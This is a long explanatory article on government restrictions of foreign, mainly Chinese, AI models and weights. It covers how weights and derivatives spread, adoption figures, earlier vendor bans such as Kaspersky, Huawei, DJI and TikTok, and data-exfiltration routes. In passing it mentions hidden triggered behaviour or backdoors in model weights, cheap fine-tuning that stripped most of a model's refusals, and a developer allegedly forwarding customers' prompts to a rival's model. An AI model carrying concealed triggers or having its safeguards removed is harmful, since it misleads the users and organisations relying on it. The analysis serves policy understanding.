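# Restricting foreign AI models and weights on national security grounds

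## What a foreign AI model is and how it reaches users

A restriction on a foreign AI model is a government measure that bars, limits or discourages the use of an AI system developed by a company in another country. Governments usually cite national security. Officials fear that the system could pass data to a rival government, behave badly in ways that ordinary testing misses, or slant its answers to favor the country it came from. They also fear depending on a supplier they do not trust. Since early 2025, the debate has mostly been about Chinese language models, which read and write text and computer code.

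Governments have banned foreign telephone equipment on similar grounds. A telephone switch sits in one place and was bought from a seller, whereas a language model is a file that can be copied. Many Chinese developers publish their models, and a copy works without the developer's help or knowledge. "Using a Chinese model" can therefore mean sending private letters to a server in China or running a program on a laptop with no network connection.

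### Weights, training and derivatives

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The computation is mostly multiplication and addition, using learned numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights. A computer runs the model on real text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts each weight slightly to make that token more probable. After training on trillions of tokens, the weights encode what the model has learned about grammar, chemistry, or how to handle political topics, but they contain no separate list of facts or instructions that an inspector could read.

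Further training, or fine-tuning, typically uses the same procedure as the original training but starts from finished weights and uses far fewer examples. A bank might fine-tune a model on its old correspondence with customers. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of what the original training did, and much of what the first developer put into the model usually survives, whether or not the new developer wants it. The result is a derivative model. People also make derivatives by compressing a model, so that each weight takes up less memory, or by merging the weights of two models into one.

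Distillation is a less direct way to derive one model from another. A developer puts questions to one model and trains another on the answers, without needing the first model's weights. In *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that federal investigations had found that major Chinese developers distilled American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. American technology companies had earlier rejected the charge that Kimi, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was built on stolen material. According to the think tank CEPA, their letter asked policymakers not to confuse a technique that every major laboratory uses with unlawful copying. Whether or not the charge against Kimi is true, a model's national origin can be a matter of degree, because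 a Chinese model may owe some of its ability to an American one, and an American product may run on Chinese weights.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Many people call such models "open source", but *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, from the Wilson Center, describes stricter definitions that also require the developer to disclose the training data and method. The memory needed to run a model is proportional to its number of weights. A model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes each, needs about 16 gigabytes, which a good laptop has. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that started much of the present argument, has 671 billion weights and needs a rack of specialised chips. Most people therefore use large models through a hosted service, an app or programming interface that sends their prompts to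 a model on someone else's servers.

### Four routes to the user

A foreign model can reach a user through the developer's app or interface, through a domestic cloud company that runs the published weights, on the user's own machines, or inside a domestic product built on a model derived from it. The original developer has much more power over the user in some of these cases than in others.

| Route | Can the developer see prompts? | Can the developer change the model later? | Can the developer cut off access? |
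|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app or interface | Yes | Yes, without notice | Yes |
| Weights run by a domestic cloud company | No, but the cloud company may be able to | No; the cloud company decides which version runs | Not to the copy already downloaded, though it can withhold later versions |
| Weights run on the user's own machines | No | No | Not to the copy already downloaded, though it can withhold later versions |
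| A domestic product built on a derivative | No, but the product's maker may be able to | No, but the product's maker can | Not to the derivative, but the product's maker can |

The answers about prompts assume that the software around the weights sends nothing abroad and that the domestic company runs the weights itself. If the company forwards requests to the developer's interface instead, the top row applies. The House committees likewise found that a company which keeps the models on American servers is much less likely to pass its users' data straight to China, according to the news agency IANS in *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The answers in the other two columns follow from the fact that the weights are a file, and developers lose control once they publish it, as Khawam (2026) says in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.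 A developer can still attach terms to a licence, and some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, but a licence gives the developer only a legal claim and no way to shut the model off.

Suppose an American furniture shop wants to use a Chinese model to answer its customers. A customer writes that a sofa arrived torn, gives the order number and address, and says they are home only on Thursday.

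If the shop uses the developer's own interface, its software sends that text, probably with the order record attached, to the developer's servers. The developer then has the address and knows when the house is empty. It may also replace the model, and the replies may get better or worse without the shop changing anything. The shop will stop getting replies if the developer leaves the American market or either government bans the two from doing business.

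The shop can instead rent the same model from an American cloud company. The message then goes to a data centre in, say, Ohio, and the Chinese developer need never learn that the shop exists. But the shop has to trust the cloud company, which may be able to read the message and may one day retire the model. The shop can also buy servers, download the weights and run the model itself. The message then stays in the building and no outside company can switch the model off, but the shop has to pay for the hardware and for somebody to keep it running and secure. This control is a large part of the commercial case for open weights. An industry letter on Microsoft's website (2026) stresses that customers can keep hold of their own data and avoid being locked in to one provider.

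The customer could get the same reply under all three arrangements because the weights are the same. Running the model in Ohio keeps the customer's address out of China, but it doesn't change behaviour that training put into the weights, such as avoiding a subject or writing careless code under certain conditions. A government worried only about data could therefore examine only the developer's own service, but if it is worried about behaviour, it has to examine the weights wherever they run.

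If the shop fine-tunes the model on its old replies and sells the result to other shops under its own name, those shops have a domestic product built on a derivative, and they may never learn which model it came from. In a similar case, Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot. The committees say this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model.

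### How far Chinese models have spread

The committees opened their investigation in April 2026 with letters to Anysphere and the short-term rental company Airbnb, and added the delivery company DoorDash in July. All three supplied documents and briefed committee staff. The outlets IANS and Bot Mutiny, in *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), give the main figures.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. An assistant that uses them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another model summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had earlier called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. DoorDash told House committees that its engineers had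 downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers and that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families. One of these models is part of a larger system and could take up to six months to replace, but DoorDash said it could replace the models in most of its other uses almost immediately.

DoorDash's count of 25 model families probably mixes important systems with modest ones, because it includes any family on which the company had spent at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs, a low bar for a company of that size. The committees also picked only three companies, which they call "illustrative, not exhaustive". These cases show that large American businesses do daily work with Chinese models, but not what fraction of businesses do. Sales figures would not show that either, since Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no commercial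 agreement with any of them.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked downloads of about 1,500 prominent open language models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026 Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, about 56% of the total, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Chinese downloads had grown almost twelvefold in a year and American downloads about fourfold. Qwen alone accounts for 942 million. The House committees give a lower share for Chinese models, 41% of downloads over the preceding year on the leading repository, probably because they count more kinds of model than *The ATOM Report* does.

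Downloads are a poor measure of use, however, because Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files. An automated test that fetches the same small model every night adds to the total each time, while a company that downloads a model once and serves millions of people with it adds one. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights make up about three quarters of downloads, and Qwen's lead depends heavily on them. The results are more mixed among large models. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with a target for its size class. Two American models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, had roughly 17 to 20 times their target, while two Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7, fell well below theirs.

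Still, other measures point the same way as the raw counts:

- **Paid traffic.** OpenRouter is an American service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. Among the open models it serves most, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the fourteen months to January 2026, by Lambert and Brand's count. Uren (2026), in *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models*, reports that in August 2026 open-weight models received 60% of the token requests from the United States, and that most of these models were Chinese.
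- **Research.** *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) covers papers on language models. Where a paper used a single model family and that family was open-weight, the choice was Chinese in 60.5% of cases.
- **Derivatives.** Chinese models were the base for 70% of the new derivatives that Lambert and Brand recorded in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023.

OpenRouter's customers shop around between models, often on price, so they are not typical users. But its data exclude models that companies run on their own machines, and the committees warn that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models.

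Derivatives are the hardest to count, and they far outnumber the originals. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) counts 189 official releases and 1,792 community derivatives in a sample of American and Chinese open-weight models from a public leaderboard. It identifies a derivative's parent from the base model the uploader declared, links to a model family, or the derivative's name. Such a count can miss a model whose maker declares nothing and picks a new name, as might have happened with Composer 2.

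### Why the question became urgent, and foreign to whom

In January 2025 DeepSeek released an open-weight reasoning model that was much better than most outsiders had expected from China. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have speculated ever since that Beijing would force its developers to stop releasing weights openly, but the releases kept coming. By September 2026 most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, according to Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. That month the US standards agency NIST said that the newest model from Zhipu, a company on the US export blacklist known as the Entity List, was the most capable open-weight model yet for cyberattacks. The committees cite an estimate that about $4,400 was enough to cut the model's refusals of harmful requests from roughly 95%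 to between 3% and 6%. A ban on domestic use would not stop attackers abroad from using those weights, so this danger is a weaker argument for such a ban than it first seems.

On 16 October 2026, Beijing also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology but not access through programming interfaces. Days later, an account affiliated with Chinese state media announced that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). The draft covers nearly the opposite of what an importing country worried about data would restrict. It leaves out hosted services, which send foreigners' prompts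 to the developer, and covers weights, which a foreign user can keep.

For China, the foreign models of concern are American. The Jamestown Foundation observes that holding the weights lets Chinese government, financial and military users work offline on classified data, with no foreign provider able to cut them off. The fear of being cut off has some basis, since in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to restrict access to one of its models by nationality. The consultant Paul Triolo, quoted in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic told to cut off non-U.S. access*, called it the first order of its kind from any government.

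For most countries, both the American service and the Chinese download are foreign. For an official in Nairobi, the three answers in the top row of the table above would be the same if the company were American. Stanford FSI, in *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, expects such countries to seek assured access to foreign models while they build some capacity of their own, partly by modifying foreign open models. After the Anthropic order, Saif Khan predicted that much of the world would, at least on the margin, prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier ones (Axios, *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026). Free weights can also create dependence. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, says China gives the model away and then sells the cloud services and equipment around it, and compares this approach to Huawei's in telecommunications.

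## What earlier vendor bans and investment reviews rested on

Governments excluded foreign technology companies long before Chinese language models became a concern. The United States has taken Russian antivirus software off federal computers, pushed Chinese equipment out of telephone networks, closed its market to new foreign drone models and made Chinese owners sell apps. In most of these cases, officials based their argument on what the company's home government could make it do and what its product would then allow. They published little proof that the company had already done harm.

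### The test that CFIUS applies

The plainest version of this reasoning comes from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, or CFIUS, a group of federal departments, led by the Treasury, that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. CFIUS must assess three things before it blocks a deal or attaches conditions to it:

- **Threat:** whether the foreign buyer has the intent and capability to impair national security.
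- **Vulnerability:** how far the nature of the American business leaves national security open to such harm.
- **Consequence:** what could reasonably follow if the buyer exploited that vulnerability.

The committee also needs "credible evidence" of the risk and must find that other laws, apart from the president's emergency economic powers, don't adequately address it.

If a Chinese arms manufacturer buys a bakery in Ohio, the threat is high but the vulnerability is close to nothing. A Canadian pension fund buying the company that guards a nuclear plant's computers poses almost no threat, though the vulnerability is high. The committee should be more concerned if the arms manufacturer buys the security company, because both threat and vulnerability would then be high.

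CFIUS staff apply the test to eight kinds of risk in a matrix for companies planning a deal. Several fit an AI model well. "Personal data security" would cover what users type into a hosted service, "cybersecurity" would cover a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off), and "supply assurance" would cover a provider that might cut its customers off. None of the eight covers influence over what people read or believe, though the staff call the list illustrative.

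The definitions assume a purchase, so "vulnerability" means a weakness in the American business. For a vendor, it means what the product exposes once a customer installs it. With that change, the test works for bans as well as investments, and it shows which part of the argument mattered most in each case.

### Kaspersky

Antivirus software needs more access than almost any other program. It runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can inspect every file, and it receives frequent updates from its maker. Kaspersky, a Moscow company, had this access to US federal computers until September 2017. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notification of Issuance of Binding Operational Directive 17-01* (2017) gave civilian agencies 30 days to find Kaspersky products on their systems, 60 days to plan their removal and 90 days to begin it. An agency could comply and still be running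 Kaspersky code, because the directive did not cover code embedded in other companies' products.

The Center for Internet Security's *Cyber Alert* (2017) gives the Department of Homeland Security's reasons for banning Kaspersky software: its broad access to files, ties between Kaspersky officials and the Russian government, and Russian law. On the law, the department relied on a report by the legal scholar Peter Maggs, which, according to Lawfare, supported the view that Russian intelligence could use legal pressure on the company to reach Americans' data. Mayer Brown's *BIS Issues First ICTS Ban Prohibiting Sales and Updates to Kaspersky Products* (2024) also cites press reports that Russian hackers used the company's software to take secret files from a National Security Agency contractor's computer. Kaspersky (2017) denied having inappropriate ties with any government. The Internet Governance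 Project (2018), an academic group that followed the litigation, objected that the case record contained no evidence of actual cooperation with Moscow, only concern about how Russian laws might apply. Congress widened the ban anyway, and an appeals court let it stand.

Seven years later the Commerce Department barred Kaspersky from selling its software to anyone in the United States. This was the department's first product ban under its ICTS powers, which let it prohibit dealings in information and communications technology from foreign adversaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) gives three grounds. Kaspersky must obey Russian intelligence requests, which the company did not dispute. Its software could find sensitive data on a customer's computer and send it to servers that staff in Russia could reach. Its updates could carry malicious code, or be withheld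 from chosen customers to leave them exposed to a known virus.

The department wrote that the antivirus was a risk because someone could use it strategically against the United States, however well it caught malware, so it did not need to show that the product worked badly. It added that Kaspersky would not have to plant anything, because a company that scans millions of machines learns which ones run which flawed programs, and that list is valuable to an attacker.

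Kaspersky offered to change its American staffing and operations and proposed further technical safeguards. The department refused them all because the company's leaders could change its data policies at any time, engineers abroad would still write the code, and none of the safeguards dealt with the deliberate withholding of updates. The full reasoning is in a confidential appendix, so outsiders can't check whether tougher conditions might have worked.

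The US ban on new sales of Kaspersky software took effect on 20 July 2024, and the ban on updates on 29 September. The prohibition also covered Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, because customers can't guard against software whose source they don't know. Kaspersky began closing its American business on the day the sales ban took effect, according to International Trade Insights (2024).

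### Huawei and ZTE

Huawei and ZTE make the switches, routers and base stations that carry telephone calls and internet traffic. Whoever maintains such equipment can often access it remotely and install new software, and could in principle copy or stop what passes through it. In October 2012 the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that neither Chinese company could be trusted to be free of state influence. Much of its unclassified report dealt with what the companies would not tell it, such as their relationship with the Communist Party and the extent of their state financing. The committee did not publish any example of a backdoor in equipment used in the United States, though it put further material in a classified annex.

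The House Intelligence Committee's 2012 report on Huawei and ZTE urged federal agencies to keep the companies' parts out of sensitive systems, but it could only encourage private carriers to look elsewhere. Many did not. Small rural carriers kept buying the equipment because it was affordable and worked, according to the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee. Binding measures came years later. An August 2018 law barred federal agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment. In March 2021 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve radio equipment before anyone can sell it in the United States, put both companies on its Covered List of unacceptable security risks, and in November 2022 it stopped approving their new products. By then Congress was paying carriers to remove the equipment they had installed.

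The United States also restricted what ZTE and Huawei could buy. In 2018 it cut ZTE off from American parts for breaking a settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea, and ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. In May 2019 it put Huawei on the Entity List, its export blacklist. These export controls did not directly protect American networks, but they determined what happened to Huawei in Britain.

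### Britain's attempt to test Huawei instead

British carriers had relied on Huawei since the mid-2000s, and the government chose to inspect the equipment. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in 2010. Huawei paid for it, but its security experts were independent of the company, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired its oversight board. No other government has published as long a record of testing a supplier it distrusted.

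The centre's staff had access to Huawei's source code, the text that programmers write, and searched it for vulnerabilities. They also tried to confirm that British networks were running the same code. A telephone switch runs a binary, a file of machine instructions that another program builds from the source code, so finding no flaws in the source doesn't show that the switch is safe if its binary was built from different code. The obvious check is to rebuild the binary from the inspected source and compare it with the one in use. Huawei's build process was so irregular that for years the evaluators could not do this reliably.

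In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the HCSEC Oversight Board advised that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". In its report on 2017–18, the board could give "only limited assurance" of that. A year later it saw no material progress and warned that the risk of future Huawei products would be difficult to manage until the company fixed how it developed software.

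The defects were mostly signs of carelessness. In one base station product, the evaluators found 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, along with hundreds of partial copies. When someone discovers a flaw in such a library, the manufacturer has to fix every copy, and with so many it will probably miss some. The evaluators also found widespread use of functions that copy data without checking whether it fits in the space available, a well-known weakness that attackers exploit. ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports* describes one flaw, found in 2019, that Huawei fixed before anyone could exploit it, and says that the number of vulnerabilities had risen significantly since 2018. That increase is hard to interpret, because a better search finds more flaws even if the software is not getting worse. In 2021 the board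 saw considerable progress in some areas but "no overall improvement" over three years, according to Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear*.

The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the "serious and systematic defects" reported in 2019 (quoted in Skadden, *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei*, 2019). That judgement covered only the defects the centre had found. Others could have remained hidden, and a saboteur has good reason to make a backdoor look like an ordinary mistake. The government also could not learn from reviewing code what China might later order Huawei to do. Still, the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) noted that its limited assurance did not mean British networks were more vulnerable than the year before. The centre also made known flaws easier to fix, which is useful even with a trusted supplier.

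In January 2020 the British government compromised by classing Huawei as a high-risk vendor, keeping it out of the most sensitive parts of the network, and capping its share of the rest at 35%. Six months later it banned new purchases of Huawei's 5G equipment from the end of 2020 and told carriers to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The United States had tightened its export rules that May, so that Huawei could no longer rely on American technology to make its chips. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar components, and that the centre could not vouch for the result. This was the official reason for the ban, and the centre had not found a backdoor in the meantime. The United States was also pressing Britain heavily to exclude the company, so it is hard to tell how far the technical advice decided the matter.

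### DJI

DJI drones carry cameras, record where they have flown, and receive software updates from their Chinese manufacturer. They are cheap and good, and the House committees note that police departments, farmers and power companies came to depend on them.

Congress required the FCC to put the Chinese drone makers DJI and Autel on the Covered List by 23 December 2025 unless a national security agency cleared them, according to Mondaq's *In Unexpected First-of-Its-Kind Action, FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*. This reversed the usual burden, since DJI could be listed without anyone finding that it was dangerous.

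The government went further on 21 December, when a White House group of security agencies sent the FCC a determination against drones from every foreign country. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) reproduces it. The agencies argued, much as in the case against Kaspersky, that foreign laws could compel a maker to hand over images and location data, or to disable drones through an update. They also raised concerns about drones in general, including their use by drug cartels, their role in Ukraine and the danger to crowds at the 2026 World Cup. The determination presents no technical finding about any DJI model. The agencies also argued that the United States needs its own drone industry, which is a reason to keep out imports even from trustworthy makers.

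The resulting rule covers drones based on where they are made. The threat part of CFIUS's test plays almost no role, because a drone made in Norway is covered just like one made in Shenzhen unless the Defense or Homeland Security department clears it. DJI and Autel stay covered even if they move production to the United States.

The December rule stopped approvals of new models but left many approved ones on sale. In July 2026 the FCC proposed to end the import and marketing of previously approved equipment from nine companies, though owners could still fly what they had (sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law*, 2026). In August it proposed the same for approved DJI models with thermal cameras, laser scanners or spraying systems (Popa, 2026, *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved*). Moon (2026) reports in *FCC plans to ban companies selling DJI products under other brands* that several companies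 suspected of disguising DJI products this way could lose access to the American market. The Pentagon separately lists DJI as a Chinese military company, but a lower court must now reconsider that listing because one of its grounds had no public rationale (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026, *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist*).

### Grindr, StayNTouch and TikTok

CFIUS originally had no power to block foreign purchases. Congress gave the president that power in 1988, after a run of Japanese investments raised fears about losing critical technologies, according to the *CFIUS Handbook* (2024). Thirty years later, the committee's reviews had expanded to include a dating app.

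The Chinese games company Kunlun bought Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay and bisexual men, in two steps in 2016 and 2018, without seeking CFIUS review. Reuters reported in 2019 that Kunlun had given engineers in Beijing access to the personal information of millions of Americans, including private messages and HIV status. CFIUS pressed Kunlun to sell Grindr, and Kunlun did so in 2020 for about $600 million. The committee never publicly explained its decision, but its likely concern was that a foreign intelligence service could use such records to blackmail a soldier or an official.

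StayNTouch sold software that hotels use to manage bookings and check-ins. In March 2020 President Trump ordered its Chinese owner, Beijing Shiji, to sell the company within 120 days and to immediately stop using it to access guest data. The order cited credible evidence of a threat without describing it. Hotel records show who stayed where, on which night and sometimes with whom. In both cases the vulnerability was a database that the American business already held, and the purchase gave a Chinese owner access to it.

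TikTok came under CFIUS review because its Chinese parent, ByteDance, had bought Musical.ly in 2017 for about $1 billion. Musical.ly was also a Shanghai company, but its lip-syncing app had millions of American users and an American business behind it. ByteDance did not ask CFIUS to approve the purchase, and it moved those users to TikTok in 2018. CFIUS opened a review in 2019, and in August 2020 the president ordered ByteDance to give up the American assets and data. ByteDance challenged the order and began negotiating with the government.

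They were negotiating a mitigation agreement, a contract in which the companies accept conditions so that a deal can stand. The sample terms in the CFIUS matrix include source code reviews, limits on who can access the data, outside monitors and government inspection. CFIUS requires that any terms be likely to work and that the government be able to verify compliance with them, monitor them and enforce them.

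ByteDance submitted its fullest draft in August 2022. Under it, a separate American subsidiary would control Americans' data, and the government could veto the subsidiary's directors. The American company Oracle would store that data and inspect TikTok's code, and the government could have the service suspended if ByteDance broke certain terms. TikTok called the plan Project Texas and says it spent more than $2 billion on it.

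The government rejected ByteDance's draft agreement. Officials later told the courts that Oracle had put TikTok's source code at some 2 billion lines and had estimated that a review would take three years, while ByteDance kept changing the code. Some American data would still have flowed to China under exceptions in the draft, and ByteDance would still have developed the recommendation algorithm, which chooses the videos each person sees. The officials did not believe they could detect a breach in time, and they did not trust ByteDance to report one. The draft offered more oversight than any other social network accepts, but CFIUS asks whether the terms settle the particular risk, and no other large network in the United States had a parent company in Beijing.

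The evidence about TikTok was unusually direct on data access but much thinner on propaganda. In December 2022 ByteDance admitted that employees had obtained American journalists' data while trying to trace leaks. The government conceded that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States, so it argued from China's ability to do so and its conduct elsewhere.

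In April 2024 Congress gave ByteDance until January 2025 to sell TikTok, or app stores and hosting companies would have to drop it. The Supreme Court upheld the law, and President Trump then put off enforcing it for a year. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok's American data and content moderation. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each own 15% of it, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. The venture licenses ByteDance's algorithm and retrains it on American data. Much of this arrangement comes from Project Texas, and Oracle again guards the data and checks the code. The main difference is that ByteDance no longer owns a controlling share.

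### Manus, and why screening does not reach a download

China also reviews purchases on security grounds, and in 2026 it ordered the American company Meta to undo its purchase of Manus. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that browses the web and writes reports for its user. The founders built it in China and moved the company to Singapore in 2025, and Meta bought the company that December for about $2 billion. In January the Chinese commerce ministry said it would check the deal against rules on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). By March the authorities had barred two co-founders from leaving China, as The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026) reports. On 27 April the planning agency cancelled the purchase in a one-line statement.

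China gave no reasons for blocking Meta's acquisition of the AI startup Manus. The Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) attributes the decision to apparent concern about losing advanced technology, which is one of the eight risks in the CFIUS matrix. Manus had no large model of its own. Caixin reports a Chinese lawyer's view that the software Manus had built around other companies' models, for planning tasks and calling tools, might still fall under China's export restrictions.

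Undoing the deal took months. In June, early investors, including the Chinese company Tencent, were planning to buy Manus back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In August, Manus told some users that it would delete data they had generated since Meta took over and asked them to back it up first, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By September, the company was independent again under its founders, TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports. Being based in Singapore had not put Manus out of Beijing's reach, because its founders and much of what they had built came from China.

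A government can undo a foreign purchase of a company because the shares can be returned to the seller. The Treasury Department describes CFIUS's core authority as the review of mergers, acquisitions and takeovers involving foreign persons, and Congress has since added certain smaller investments and property deals. Downloading a model's weights does not fall into any of these categories. When Airbnb copies the weights of Alibaba's Qwen onto its own servers, Alibaba gets no shares in Airbnb, no seat on its board and no access to its guests' data. CFIUS could review an attempt by Moonshot to buy Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, but it had no such authority when Anysphere built Composer 2 on Moonshot's weights.

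A government that wants to restrict downloads of a foreign model therefore needs powers over the technology itself. The ICTS powers behind the Kaspersky sales ban are the closest American precedent, because they depend on who supplied a product and do not require a change of ownership.

### Whether Chinese models are another Huawei

In their report, the House committees compare foreign AI models to technology from Huawei, ZTE and DJI. They describe a pattern in which cheap foreign technology spreads because it solves real problems, the US government notices late, and removal takes years. They argue that AI models are a harder case because a company can download a model once, rename it and build it into other products.

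Earlier vendor bans are partly comparable to restrictions on AI models. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot answer to the same state as Huawei, and China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support intelligence work. Hidden spread is also a concern in both cases, and may be worse with AI models. Kaspersky code turned up inside other companies' products, and the FCC suspects that DJI drones are being sold under other names, but those sellers still needed a supplier. A derivative model needs no shipment, and its maker may have no dealings with the original developer.

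The comparison with foreign AI models is weakest on access. A carrier that buys a Huawei base station needs Huawei, or someone with Huawei's software, for as long as the equipment runs. Downloaded weights run without a connection to the developer or updates from it. Of the Commerce Department's three grounds against Kaspersky, the first would apply to a Chinese developer almost word for word. The other two depended on a channel through which data could leave and updates could be delivered or withheld. A hosted service has such a channel, but a copy running on a company's own closed network does not.

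The Chinese state could compel a developer that hosts its model to hand over a customer's prompts at any time, or to give one customer a different model from everyone else. With published weights, it would have to act before release, without knowing who would download the file or how they would use it, and it could not correct a mistake in copies already downloaded. A backdoor would still be possible, but it would be less precise than Kaspersky's daily updates. If a company lets a model run commands and use the internet, as it might with a coding agent, the model gains some of the access that antivirus software has, and hidden behaviour in the weights could do more damage.

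The British evaluators struggled to show that the Huawei code they had read was the code running in the network. With model weights, a short digital fingerprint can confirm in seconds that the file in the laboratory is identical to the file in use. But the evaluators could read Huawei's code and point to the faulty line, and nobody can yet read a model's weights in that way. Any model also sometimes gives odd answers, so a deliberate flaw would be hard to tell from an accidental one.

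AI models are also usually easier to replace than telecom equipment, because no one has to work on cell towers. DoorDash expected to replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately. Finding models that have spread under other names is harder. Dependence also grows if customers rely on new releases, which the developer or the Chinese government could withhold.

Kaspersky and TikTok are closer precedents than Huawei for a hosted Chinese AI service. Running the same weights on domestic servers builds in much of the protection that Project Texas tried to secure by contract. None of the earlier cases is a good match for the weights themselves. The nearest is the Banbury centre's search for deliberate flaws among accidental ones, but its staff could read source code, and weights have no equivalent.

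## Checking where users' data goes

Data exfiltration means passing users' data to a party that should not have it. With an AI model, the data is mostly what people type, such as questions about an illness, drafts of contracts, or source code with passwords left in it. Whether a rival government could get this text depends on which computers handle it in readable form and who can give orders to the people running them.

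### Following a prompt

Suppose the furniture shop sends its customer's complaint about the torn sofa to a Chinese developer's interface. The shop's software normally encrypts the message first, so the internet provider sees only scrambled data. The developer's server then decrypts it because the model has to process the actual words. The text may then remain in a saved chat history, engineers' logs for tracing faults, the training data for the next model, or a contractor's computers. A thief could steal any of these copies, or a government could demand them, and the shop cannot tell how many exist.

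The developer may even pass the text to a competitor. In September 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot of silently forwarding its customers' requests to Claude, Anthropic's model, and displaying the replies as if Kimi had written them. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that some of the forwarded requests contained sensitive data, in one case working credentials tied to a Russian defence agency. Anthropic is a rival of Moonshot, so its account needs some caution. But China's internet regulator took the matter seriously enough to investigate both Moonshot and DeepSeek, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. If the accusation is right, a Chinese service was sending its users' text to an American company.

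Renting the same model from an American cloud company moves the readable copies to that company's servers, though some of these companies will agree by contract to keep no record of prompts. If the shop runs the model itself, an intruder or a domestic court could still obtain the copies on its machines. If the shop uses a product built on a derivative of the model, the product's maker and the maker's cloud provider may both hold copies.

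Fine-tuning adds another risk, because models can memorise passages of their training text. If the shop fine-tunes a model on old letters and sells the model, a buyer may be able to extract a customer's address from it. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection warns in its *Jahresbericht 2025* that removing personal data from a language model can mean retraining it or deleting it, along with every published copy.

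### What Chinese and American authorities can demand

China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support intelligence work and keep secret what they learn of it. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when the police or state security agencies seek data to protect national security or investigate a crime. Under the Cybersecurity Law, network operators must also give those agencies technical help. A company that stores its users' chats in China, as DeepSeek does, is subject to all three laws.

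Lawyers disagree about how far these duties go. The intelligence law requires support "in accordance with law", and the Data Security Law strict approval procedures. Lawyers acting for Huawei argued in 2018 that no Chinese law let the state order an equipment maker to plant backdoors or spy on its customers. Sceptics answer that such limits matter little when no independent court will enforce them against the security services. Outsiders can't settle this by looking at practice, because China doesn't publish how often its agencies ask for data, and a company that received a demand might have to keep it secret. China's foreign ministry has denied asking companies to collect or store data illegally, but this denial doesn't cover legal requests.

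The state also has leverage that doesn't depend on the intelligence law. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) explains that the regulator investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot licenses AI services, polices the transfer of data abroad, and can order a product withdrawn without going to court. A company under such a regulator has good reason to agree even to a request it might legally resist.

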